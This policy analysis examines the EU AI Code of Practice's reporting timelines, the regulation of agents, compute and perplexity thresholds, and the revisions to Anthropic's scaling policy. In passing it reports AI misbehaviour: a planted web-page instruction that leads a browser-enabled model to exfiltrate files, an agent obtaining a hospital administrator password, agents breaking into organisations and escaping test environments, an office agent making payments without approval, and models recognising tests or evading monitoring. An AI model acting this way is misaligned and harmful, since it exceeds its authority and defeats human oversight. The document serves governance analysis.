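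The rules leave a bigger gap for older models. The six-month rule covers only a provider's most capable models, so a model can fall outside it when the provider releases a more capable one, even if millions of people still use the old one. The provider then has to update the older model's report only when it notices a reason to.

The exception for similarly safe models also has a weakness, since it gives providers a long time to respond if their model shares a flaw with the reference model. To qualify, a model must create no risk scenarios materially different from the reference model's, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped, although it must still act sooner if it has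 evidence that its own model's risk is unacceptable.

### A browser in June and a near miss in July

Suppose a company releases one of its most capable models on 1 March. On 10 June it launches a feature that lets the model control a web browser. On 1 July a competitor's similar model has a near miss.

| Date | Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Two weeks before release | Approve its safety framework |
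| 1 March | Release | Have completed a full risk assessment, and give the AI Office the Model Report |
| Before 10 June | Preparation of the browser feature | Complete a new full assessment and update the Model Report |
| Within five business days of approving that update | | Give the AI Office access to it |
| From 1 July | Competitor's near miss | Decide whether it undermines the Model Report or the framework, and if so update the report in a reasonable time or assess the framework |
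| About 10 December | Six months after the June update | Send another updated report, unless an exception applies |
| 1 March, next year | One year after release | Assess the framework, if not already due sooner |

Adding the browser very probably counts as a material change, because the chapter gives "access to additional tools" as an example. The company would struggle to argue that it had changed only the product around the model, because the glossary treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model.

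The new assessment must cover risks that the browser creates, such as a web page with hidden instructions that lead the model to send a customer's files to a stranger. Testers repeat the simulated attack with the browser connected, and the model now completes 7 of the 12 steps instead of 5. That is still below the working limit of 8, so the company may proceed if the other risks are also acceptable. But another improvement of the same size would take the model over the limit, and Measure 4.2 also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, so the company should prepare stronger safeguards now.

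The company may reuse results from the first assessment that still apply. The model's answers to chemistry questions, for example, may not need retesting, but the company should first check whether a browser that can find papers and suppliers changes the risk. If the new tests take the suggested 20 business days, they must begin by about mid-May. The company must normally also involve outside evaluators. If none are available and it runs a public call for 20 business days, the chapter's example, it should open the call around mid-April.

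The company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and can launch without the AI Office's permission. It has five business days after approving the updated report to give the office access to it. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, it may let the company deliver the report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company sends an interim version with its safety justification without delay. The browser could therefore be in use before anyone at the AI Office has read the full assessment.

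A company could avoid the rush by testing the model with a browser before March. If the original justification already covered the feature, launching it would not undermine that justification, and the company would have no reason to update the report in June. This rewards companies for planning ahead, and they must already give the AI Office a high-level account of their plans for developing the model over the next six months.

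The timing also changes if a customer adds the browser, because the provider has made no deliberate change and so probably has a reasonable time to respond after it finds out. The public could have the same ability for weeks before the reassessment is complete. Appendix 3.2 reduces this risk. If the provider knew that customers were connecting browsers to similar models and could not rule out the same use of its own, it should already have tested the model with a browser.

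Suppose that on 1 July the competitor's model obtains an administrator's password for a hospital network, but an employee notices and cuts off its access. The company must judge whether the two models have materially similar abilities, tendencies and affordances, and whether the event undermines its safety case. If the competitor's model used a method that the company has already tested and blocked, the company can probably leave its report unchanged. If the method was new to the company's testers, the company should reassess its model and update the report.

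A framework assessment requires stronger evidence. The near miss must be likely to indicate that the risks of at least one of the company's own models are unacceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. The near miss alone does not oblige the company to switch off the browser on 1 July.

A more basic problem is that the company may not hear about the near miss. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the chapter mentions near misses only as supporting data in those reports. It does not require the competitor to tell other companies. The company must review press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and this review would probably also turn up a well-publicised near miss. The AI Office could circulate anonymised accounts of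 the less publicised ones it learns about. Measure 2.1 already requires providers to take relevant information from the office into account when they identify risks.

### Agents built on someone else's model

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as browsers, email and code, with little human involvement. Many of the chapter's provisions address such agents. Its list of possible risk sources includes long-term planning, tool use, evading human oversight and collusion with other AI models. Its examples of safeguards include ways to identify models, special communication protocols and incident monitoring for groups of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity measures.

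They find the Act weaker on other problems that agents create. Its requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of whether an agent will carry out a long task properly. Its privacy protections do not adequately deal with an agent that moves between a person's private and professional life, and its oversight rules fit poorly with systems meant to work largely without people. They also find that the Act does too little to ensure that agents make fair decisions and that everyone shares in their benefits. The Safety and Security chapter fills few of these gaps because it covers only systemic risks. It does not cover an agent that wastes a small shop's money, and probably should not, because rules for the most dangerous models are a poor place for consumer protection.

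The division of responsibility is harder to defend. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model falls under the rules for general-purpose models. The agent is an AI system, and its provider has extensive duties only if the law classes the system as high-risk. A recruitment agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent built on the same model generally is not. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

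For now, much of the burden falls on the model's provider, which may know little about the agent. The chapter requires the provider to document how its model fits into other systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The chapter applies to model providers, so it does not require the agent's maker to tell them about a new tool. A provider could demand this information in its contracts, and the chapter encourages such cooperation, but a small agent company has little reason to volunteer information that might lead to restrictions.

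An agent can also change without a launch. Suppose an office agent remembers that its user always approves small payments, and after two months it starts making them without asking. Nobody has retrained the model, connected a tool or released a new version, so there is no date like 10 June on which someone would know to reassess it. Nannini and colleagues call such changes behavioural drift. They discuss when adaptation goes beyond what the provider expected and becomes a "substantial modification" under the Act. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

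Their conclusion concerns the rules for high-risk systems, but drift is also a problem for the Code. A material change in a model's propensities is grounds for updating a Model Report, and the office agent has arguably developed a new propensity. But another company stores the memory that caused the change, and the change may be visible only in that company's records. The provider could test agents with long-lasting memory before release, though 20 business days of testing may not show what an agent will do after a year in one office.

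Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider start with an exhaustive inventory of its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people the agent affects. The inventory would help with the office agent, because a payment made without approval would be easier to notice when checked against a list of permitted actions. The Code might work better for agents if model providers received a short version of the inventory, updated whenever the agent gained a new kind of action.

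Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act more broadly for assuming that a system has clear limits when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. The point about stable risks applies less to the Code, because its triggers for reassessment presuppose change. But when a model changes, the Code still relies on a new report, which may take weeks, while an agent can do damage within hours. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators unable to watch agents and step in where necessary. Under the Code, providers monitor their models continuously, but the AI Office learns of problems mostly through reports.

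The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside organisations raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 9 October that Commissioner Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents.

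The Code offers some support for that view. It requires lighter tests throughout a model's development, and it lists isolated test environments as one of the measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. But the full assessment and the Model Report are due only by the time of release. If an unreleased model escapes during a test, there may be no report to update, and the main route to a reassessment is the company's framework.

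### Revising the Code

The Code's own text is harder to change than a company's safety framework. Article 56(8) of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating the Code's review and adaptation "as appropriate". In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission promises to review the Code at least every two years. It says that new technology, changes in the risks or experience with applying the Act may lead to formal updates, and that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process for making them.

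No revision appears to have begun. In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still had the July 2025 text and no notice of an update. If the two-year review period runs from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. At the four-month doubling time reported earlier, the length of tasks that agents can complete would double six times between reviews.

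In a statement in the European Commission's published version of the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it recommend regular reviews, for example every two years, that involve independent experts but need not go as deep as the original nine months of drafting. They also recommend emergency updates, in "very rare and exceptional cases", that could take effect immediately. The FAQ includes a commitment to the regular reviews but does not mention emergency updates.

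An emergency update would be hard to reconcile with a voluntary code. The Commission will invite signatories to sign any new text, and the new version binds a company only if it signs again. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time. An update could take effect immediately only if companies had agreed to that in advance, and they might hesitate to accept terms they had not seen. The need for new signatures also gives companies some influence over the content, because the Commission would not want a stricter text that the main providers refuse to sign.

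A company outside the Code may have to explain how its own measures compare with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The FAQ leaves open whether a company that keeps to the old text after an update would still get the benefits of signing.

Guidance from the AI Office is a faster way to keep the Code current. Signatories have already agreed to follow it when they interpret the chapter, so they do not have to sign again each time the office issues new guidance. The office could, for example, explain what "a reasonable amount of time" means for updating a Model Report after a near miss. Using guidance to make agent companies share their inventories would be harder, because that would be a new duty for companies the chapter does not cover.

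The European Commission report of October 2026 on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk is an example of this kind of help. It interprets all three measures under Commitment 8, which also cover resources and risk culture, but focuses on Measure 8.1 because providers most needed clarification there. It sets priorities for carrying out each measure, taking account of proportionality and the EU principle that a provision should be read so that it has practical effect. Its advice is relevant to the browser example, where a company needs to have decided before 1 July who judges whether a competitor's near miss is serious. Its conclusions are recommendations, so a company could probably depart from the checklist if it had good reasons.

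The report came out 15 months after the Code and deals with one of its ten commitments. Guidance on agents may take longer. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published none by early 2026. According to Uuk, the AI Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing in mid-November whether to make agents one of its areas of work.

Companies and the AI Office can also settle questions in the Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs. The office announced the taskforce on 2 February 2026 to promote coherent application of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The taskforce can discuss a new problem within months, and its members know how the measures work in practice. But they are also the companies whose conduct the Code is supposed to improve, so the AI Office's role as chair is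 an important safeguard.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a session on 17 July. The AI Office presented ways to use data on how people use a model, both to monitor it after release and to supplement pre-release tests. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks, which cover cases where a company may consider advancing its own models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. If every company relied on such a clause, each could cite another's lower standard as a reason to relax its own. The AI Office told the signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code's text does not mention these clauses, and a company may disagree with the office about which circumstances are exceptional.

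## Thresholds that decide which models are covered

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, but applying it requires testing a model and comparing it with others. The Act therefore also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the computation in training.

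### Why the Act counts computing power

A provider can estimate training compute before it has a model to test. Engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

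Take two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
- With 400 billion parameters, 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the threshold.

On that amount of text, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The provider chooses the number of parameters and the amount of text when it plans the training, so it knows then whether the duties will apply. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Two engineers with the same records should calculate about the same amount of compute, whereas a score on hacking exercises depends on the tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers. Larger models trained on more text have generally been more capable, which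 made compute a reasonable stand-in for ability.

The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most providers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The Act also counts the compute used for this stage and for generating artificial training data. If reinforcement learning for the 70-billion-parameter model used 60 per cent as much compute as pretraining, the total would just pass 10^25.

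Compute that customers use to run a model does not count towards the thresholds. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining would work less well as companies turned to reasoning at run time to improve their models. If extra compute at run time replaced 99 per cent of training, as in Ansari's illustration, a model at ten times the EU threshold would fall to a tenth of it. Training compute also does not measure the deployment context, such as whether a model can send emails or how many hospitals use it.

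### A number that ages in both directions

As computing gets cheaper and investment grows, more companies can afford to train a model above any fixed threshold. The Code's chairs, who had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, warned about this in a statement published by the European Commission. They wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed, because only a handful of models exceeded it, but they cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. Rules written for the most advanced developers would then also apply to companies whose models are far less advanced.

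Meanwhile, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this a gain in software efficiency, and estimates it by comparing the capabilities of successive models with the compute used to train them. A rough current figure comes from a discussion in backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, where the commenter Vladimir Nesov estimated that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. If developers made a threefold gain every year, the compute needed for an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would fall as follows:

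| Years later | Training compute needed | Parameters, on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 111 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 37 billion |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 12 billion |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4 billion |

Nesov's figure is an informed guess about one set of improvements, and efficiency may not triple every year. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate. The required compute falls tenfold in about two years if efficiency triples annually, and in a little over three if it doubles.

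Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish supplied better evidence on 4 December 2026. He disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The figures include reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted. Nesov pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

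Correcting for these two trends would require moving the threshold in opposite directions. If the EU raised it to 10^26, it would relieve many companies behind the frontier, but the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the EU lowered it to catch efficient models, it would cover even more of the companies that the chairs wanted to leave out.

### How the EU can correct its threshold

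The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, which lets it update certain parts of a law without reopening the rest. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of why an amendment might be needed. The Commission can also use a delegated act to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

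A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also try to rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. This would suit a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model, but if hundreds of models exceed the threshold, the AI Office might have to judge hundreds of such arguments. The chairs asked for a "rapid and reliable" procedure for these cases. They also suggested that the Commission publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. This would narrow the rules in practice without changing the threshold.

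The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Unlike the compute threshold, these criteria partly reflect how widely people use the model.

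A higher threshold with frequent designations would probably work better than any threshold alone. Companies behind the frontier would have no duties by default, and the Commission could add efficient models individually. But designation depends on the AI Office noticing a model in time, which would be hard without the foresight unit that the chairs requested. Only providers above the threshold have to notify the Commission, so the models that most need designation are also the easiest for the office to miss.

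### Higher thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea each chose 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it. California's law, SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained or begun to train such a model. According to the National Law Review, the law's most demanding duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

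The revenue test partly solves the problem of covering too many companies. As training gets cheaper, a start-up or university may exceed 10^26 operations, but it will not face the heaviest duties unless it also has high revenue. The test is less helpful when a small company has a dangerous model. The EU has no direct equivalent. The chapter simplifies some duties for small companies, but the threshold depends only on the model.

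Schwab and colleagues used California's compute threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Published estimates put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it, so the paper counts neither country as a host. That choice was reasonable given the estimates available in July 2026. But Anthropic's disclosure shows that a company can train a frontier model with less compute than the threshold, so a low estimate alone is weak evidence that a developer is behind.

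Jurisdictions also differ in who can change the threshold. The South Korean government set its threshold in a decree under the AI Basic Act, and can amend the decree without amending the Act. In California, only the legislature can change the definition. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed this power, according to the State Assembly's analysis. They replaced it with an annual report from the Department of Technology.

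*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the review is meant to keep the law's scope from growing as more models cross the threshold. The department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it must produce annual reports after that.

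Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also lists what the department must consider. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law covers them. The determination should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify it. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but it is hard to verify because developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. A capability test could be easier for outsiders to repeat on a released model, but it would come later and involve more disputes over method.

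An annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but this one already has a timing problem. The California Department of Technology invited comments only until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Anthropic published its compute figures six months later, four weeks before the deadline for the first report. The department can still use them, since the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, but other companies and researchers had no chance to comment on them in the official consultation.

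Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it endorsed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than a rule that would mainly burden rivals. With the revenue test still in place, the lower threshold would cover efficient models from large companies without adding many small companies. It would miss efficient models from small companies, which only a capability test or a designation power like the EU's could cover.

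McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had kept the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in, and outsiders cannot easily check McCandlish's claim without knowing how much compute went into the agents' models.

None of the thresholds in the EU, California, New York or South Korea appears to have changed since it was adopted, although lawmakers have created ways to update them.

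### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes measuring the result of pretraining instead of the compute that goes into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore be a good sign of progress, regardless of how much compute it took.

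The measure is perplexity. Testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1, its loss would be 0 and its perplexity 1.

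*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what these capabilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current auditing methods to work less well. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit and what they had to achieve before crossing it.

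Pachocki's proposal differs from the EU threshold in purpose as well as in measurement. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP has further duties under the EU rules but may keep training it. Under the proposal, the developer would stop at the limit until its safety methods caught up. The rule would also state in advance what evidence would justify changing the limit. The EU's delegated acts and California's annual reports provide a procedure for changing a threshold but do not specify a result that would trigger a change.

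In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman developed the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, so the proposal is far from a rule that anyone could apply.

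A perplexity threshold accounts for efficiency gains better than a compute threshold does. If a developer reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model is just as close to the perplexity limit as before. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and argues that gains in compute efficiency are a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

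Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 600. If one company's system splits the page into 600 tokens and the other's splits it into 800, the first model's loss per token is 1.0 and the second's is 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need to test on the same text and make sure none of their models had trained on it.

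Choosing the limit is just as difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI's dangers, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quoted that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki's admission that he does not know what the next range will bring supports this criticism. Developers could still choose a cautious limit, but they could not yet claim to know that models become dangerous at that point.

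### What prediction misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

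His comparison of OpenAI's models shows the problem. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability scale, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which also had roughly the same loss, to reinforcement learning.

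OpenAI's published curve supports the same conclusion over a longer period. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, therefore came from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit adopted in 2023 would have registered almost none of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity is more informative now, but developers could shift back to reinforcement learning at any time. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text for the test.

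Kaplan also argues that a limit would be easy to game. A company could alter its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the public product has already gone through reinforcement learning and does not give them the raw pretrained model.

A limit on pretraining might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that do not behave as people intend. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Even a company that reported its loss honestly and obeyed the limit could end up with a model that was both more capable and harder to control. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that developers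 could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it proposed perplexity along with other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep loss and add measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, 凤凰网科技 reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, had already offered figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The two companies therefore agree on using several measures but disagree about how prominent perplexity should be.

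A combined capability score would capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to build one by placing results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. But the score depends on the quality of those benchmarks and on the model performing as well as it can. A provider also has to wait until the model is finished to test its capabilities, whereas it can estimate compute before training and measure loss during pretraining.

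This makes compute better suited to deciding who has to prepare a Model Report than to deciding when a company must stop training. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, its provider does unnecessary paperwork and can challenge the result. A mistaken limit on development could stop work on a safe model or let work on a dangerous one continue, so developers would need direct evidence of what the model can do and whether people can still monitor it.

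## Anthropic's safety policy and the California law on company frameworks

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required one. Anthropic published the first, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. It logged its changes and usually gave reasons, so outsiders can follow in some detail how it revised the standard.

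### Promises made in advance

When Anthropic wrote version 1 of its safety policy, its models did little more than chat, and it wanted the policy to cover dangers that did not exist yet. It therefore made a series of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) recalled in the post announcing version 3.0. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to survive and spread without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, the company would pause training or hold back the release.

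Version 1 also required Anthropic to test its models at least every three months and spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer so that they gave a warning well before a model became dangerous.

A year later, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and failed to design the tests in one field to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

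Version 2.0, published in October 2024, changed the rules that had caused the trouble. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It dropped the 1 per cent rule and the buffer, since new research could make fixed methods obsolete and nobody yet knew how large a buffer should be. The Board no longer approved a list of tests in advance, and staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold. The ASL-3 requirements now described the protection Anthropic had to achieve rather than particular controls. The company thus moved from prescribing acts towards prescribing results and a management process, much as Coglianese and Crum recommend for regulators.

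Under version 1 of Anthropic's policy, a model's ability to survive and spread on its own triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, it triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic now thought the level of ability it had chosen as the threshold did not justify ASL-3. The company also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

Anthropic amended the policy twice in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups. Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone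 seeking help with a weapon was more likely to get around the public model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with its central commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that tests could not rule out

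Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons capable of mass killing. Anthropic had ruled out this ability for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as those who had only the internet.

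Under version 2, the company had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model. This is a good way to write a threshold when tests are poor, because no one has to identify the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it could not argue that the biological risk from its models was either low or high. The models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, but passing such tests does not show that a novice could produce a weapon. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

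The new safeguards included tighter security and classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop these safeguards, and that ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost. Keeping the safeguards working was harder, and a provider can fail at this even after activating the right safeguard on time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

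By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a second threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that its judgement was "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

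### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, giving three main reasons: unclear test results had made thresholds useless for persuading other companies and governments to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. As an example of the third, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

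Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

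Suppose, for example, that tests can no longer rule out that a new model is dangerous, and the recommended safeguards will not be ready for another six months.

| Version | What Anthropic had promised |
|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | Pause training or hold back the release until the safeguards are ready |
| 2 (2024–25) | Use interim measures that make the risk acceptable. If none would, withdraw or restrict the model and train nothing more capable |
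| 3 (2026) | Publish an assessment of the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy may then decide to go ahead |

None of these promises was absolute. Earlier versions let Anthropic reconsider if another developer went ahead without similar protection. Under version 3, missing safeguards no longer lead to a pause by default, but the policy still requires delay in some situations, depending on what competitors do. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve any decision that rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

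In place of that default, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the safeguards and the reasons for continuing. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it grades publicly but does not treat as "hard commitments". It must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions.

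GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It values the reports and the Roadmap but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything comparable in return.

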